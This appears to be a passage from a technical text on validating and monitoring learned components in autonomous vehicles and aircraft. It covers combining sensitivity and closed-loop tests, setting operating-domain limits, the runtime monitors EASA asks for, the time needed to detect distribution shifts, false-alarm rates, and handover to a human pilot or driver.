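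Vehicles nearly always move along the line they point along, so a prediction of their motion should normally depend heavily on orientation. Suppose a predictor infers the direction of travel from orientation alone, and a tow truck pulls a vehicle at 10 metres per second with its body 20 degrees off the direction of travel. After two seconds, the predicted position is nearly 7 metres off to one side, or about two lane widths.

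A sensitivity test would probably have flagged orientation as a feature to examine, but it couldn't have shown that relying on it was a fault, since doing so is correct in ordinary traffic. Tests with tiny pixel changes would have been even less useful, because the cars may well have seen the pickup accurately. A closed-loop test with a vehicle towed at an angle would have exposed the fault, if the shift set had included one. Tests weighted by how often situations occur might have left this case out or given it almost no weight.

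The second collision shows why rare shifts matter more for a fleet than for one driver. Two cars with the same frozen software tend to make the same mistake, so their failures are not independent, whereas a human driver who misjudges the pickup reveals little about what the next driver will do.

### Combining the tests

Engineers can use sensitivity tests to choose which parameters to vary, then run closed-loop tests to see how the system behaves when those parameters change. Suppose an operating domain has ten parameters and each can take five values. Testing every combination would take about 9.8 million runs, or more than 18 years of simulation at one minute per run. If sensitivity tests single out three parameters, testing every combination of those takes 125 runs, or about two hours.

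The saving depends on choosing the right three features. A feature can score zero because another one backs it up, as with the two sensors and one brake, or because it never varied in the data. Engineers can reduce the risk of missing an important feature by testing features in pairs and by adding any that matter physically, whatever their scores. They should also add features that ought to change the output, such as the position of an object a robot has to grasp, to check whether the policy ignores them.

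The closed-loop tests then vary the chosen features and record the return and any safety violations. The worst setting doesn't always lie at the end of a range, and a grid of settings can miss it, so it helps to use a search algorithm to look for bad combinations. Such a search can't prove that no failures remain. The results also depend on how well the simulator matches the real world.

Engineers can also use these tests to set the limits of the operating domain. Chen and colleagues found that even robust training methods do much worse as shifts intensify, so there is usually a point at which performance becomes unacceptable. EASA allows developers to give the learned component a narrower domain than the whole aircraft. For the lane-keeping car, whose wheels reach the line when the camera is 1.6 degrees off, an engineer might set the limit at one degree and disable automatic steering beyond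 that.

### Monitoring the system in use

Such a limit helps only if the system can detect when it has crossed the limit. EASA therefore asks for runtime monitors. One checks that the range and distribution of the inputs stay within the operating domain. Others check that the outputs stay within performance limits and that the component's confidence in them is high enough. The system should also record its inputs and outputs so that the manufacturer can detect slow drift and investigate accidents.

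Checking ranges is fast but misses unusual combinations of normal values. The towed pickup's size, speed and angle were each ordinary, but their combination was strange. A better monitor for that case would compare each prediction with what the other vehicle did a moment later. Confidence monitors can miss failures because a network can stay confident until just before it fails, as KataGo's did.

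Detecting a shift in a distribution takes time. Suppose the average brightness of the images shifts by half a standard deviation. A monitor needs about 100 independent images to detect this 90% of the time, with a false alarm in only one check in 10,000. Collecting them takes five seconds at 20 images per second, and longer in practice because successive images are similar. In the unstable loop with 20% growth per step, an uncorrected deviation grows sixfold in half a second at 20 steps per second.

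Checking more often causes more false alarms. A monitor that checks 20 images per second for eight hours makes 576,000 checks, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 produces about 58 false alarms a day, and people soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Even a correct alarm may not identify the cause. Wibowo and colleagues describe identifying which component has changed, using only interaction data, as an open problem. The right response can depend on the cause, since a vehicle with a dirty camera should rely on other sensors, while one on an icy road should slow down.

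The system also needs something safe to do after the alarm. A car can often slow down and stop, although a motorway tunnel is a bad place to stop. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs a simpler backup controller or a pilot who can take over in time. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable role with training, alerts and a way to override the system. Engineers also have to test that handover in the closed loop, because the person who takes over starts from whatever position and speed the policy left the vehicle in.
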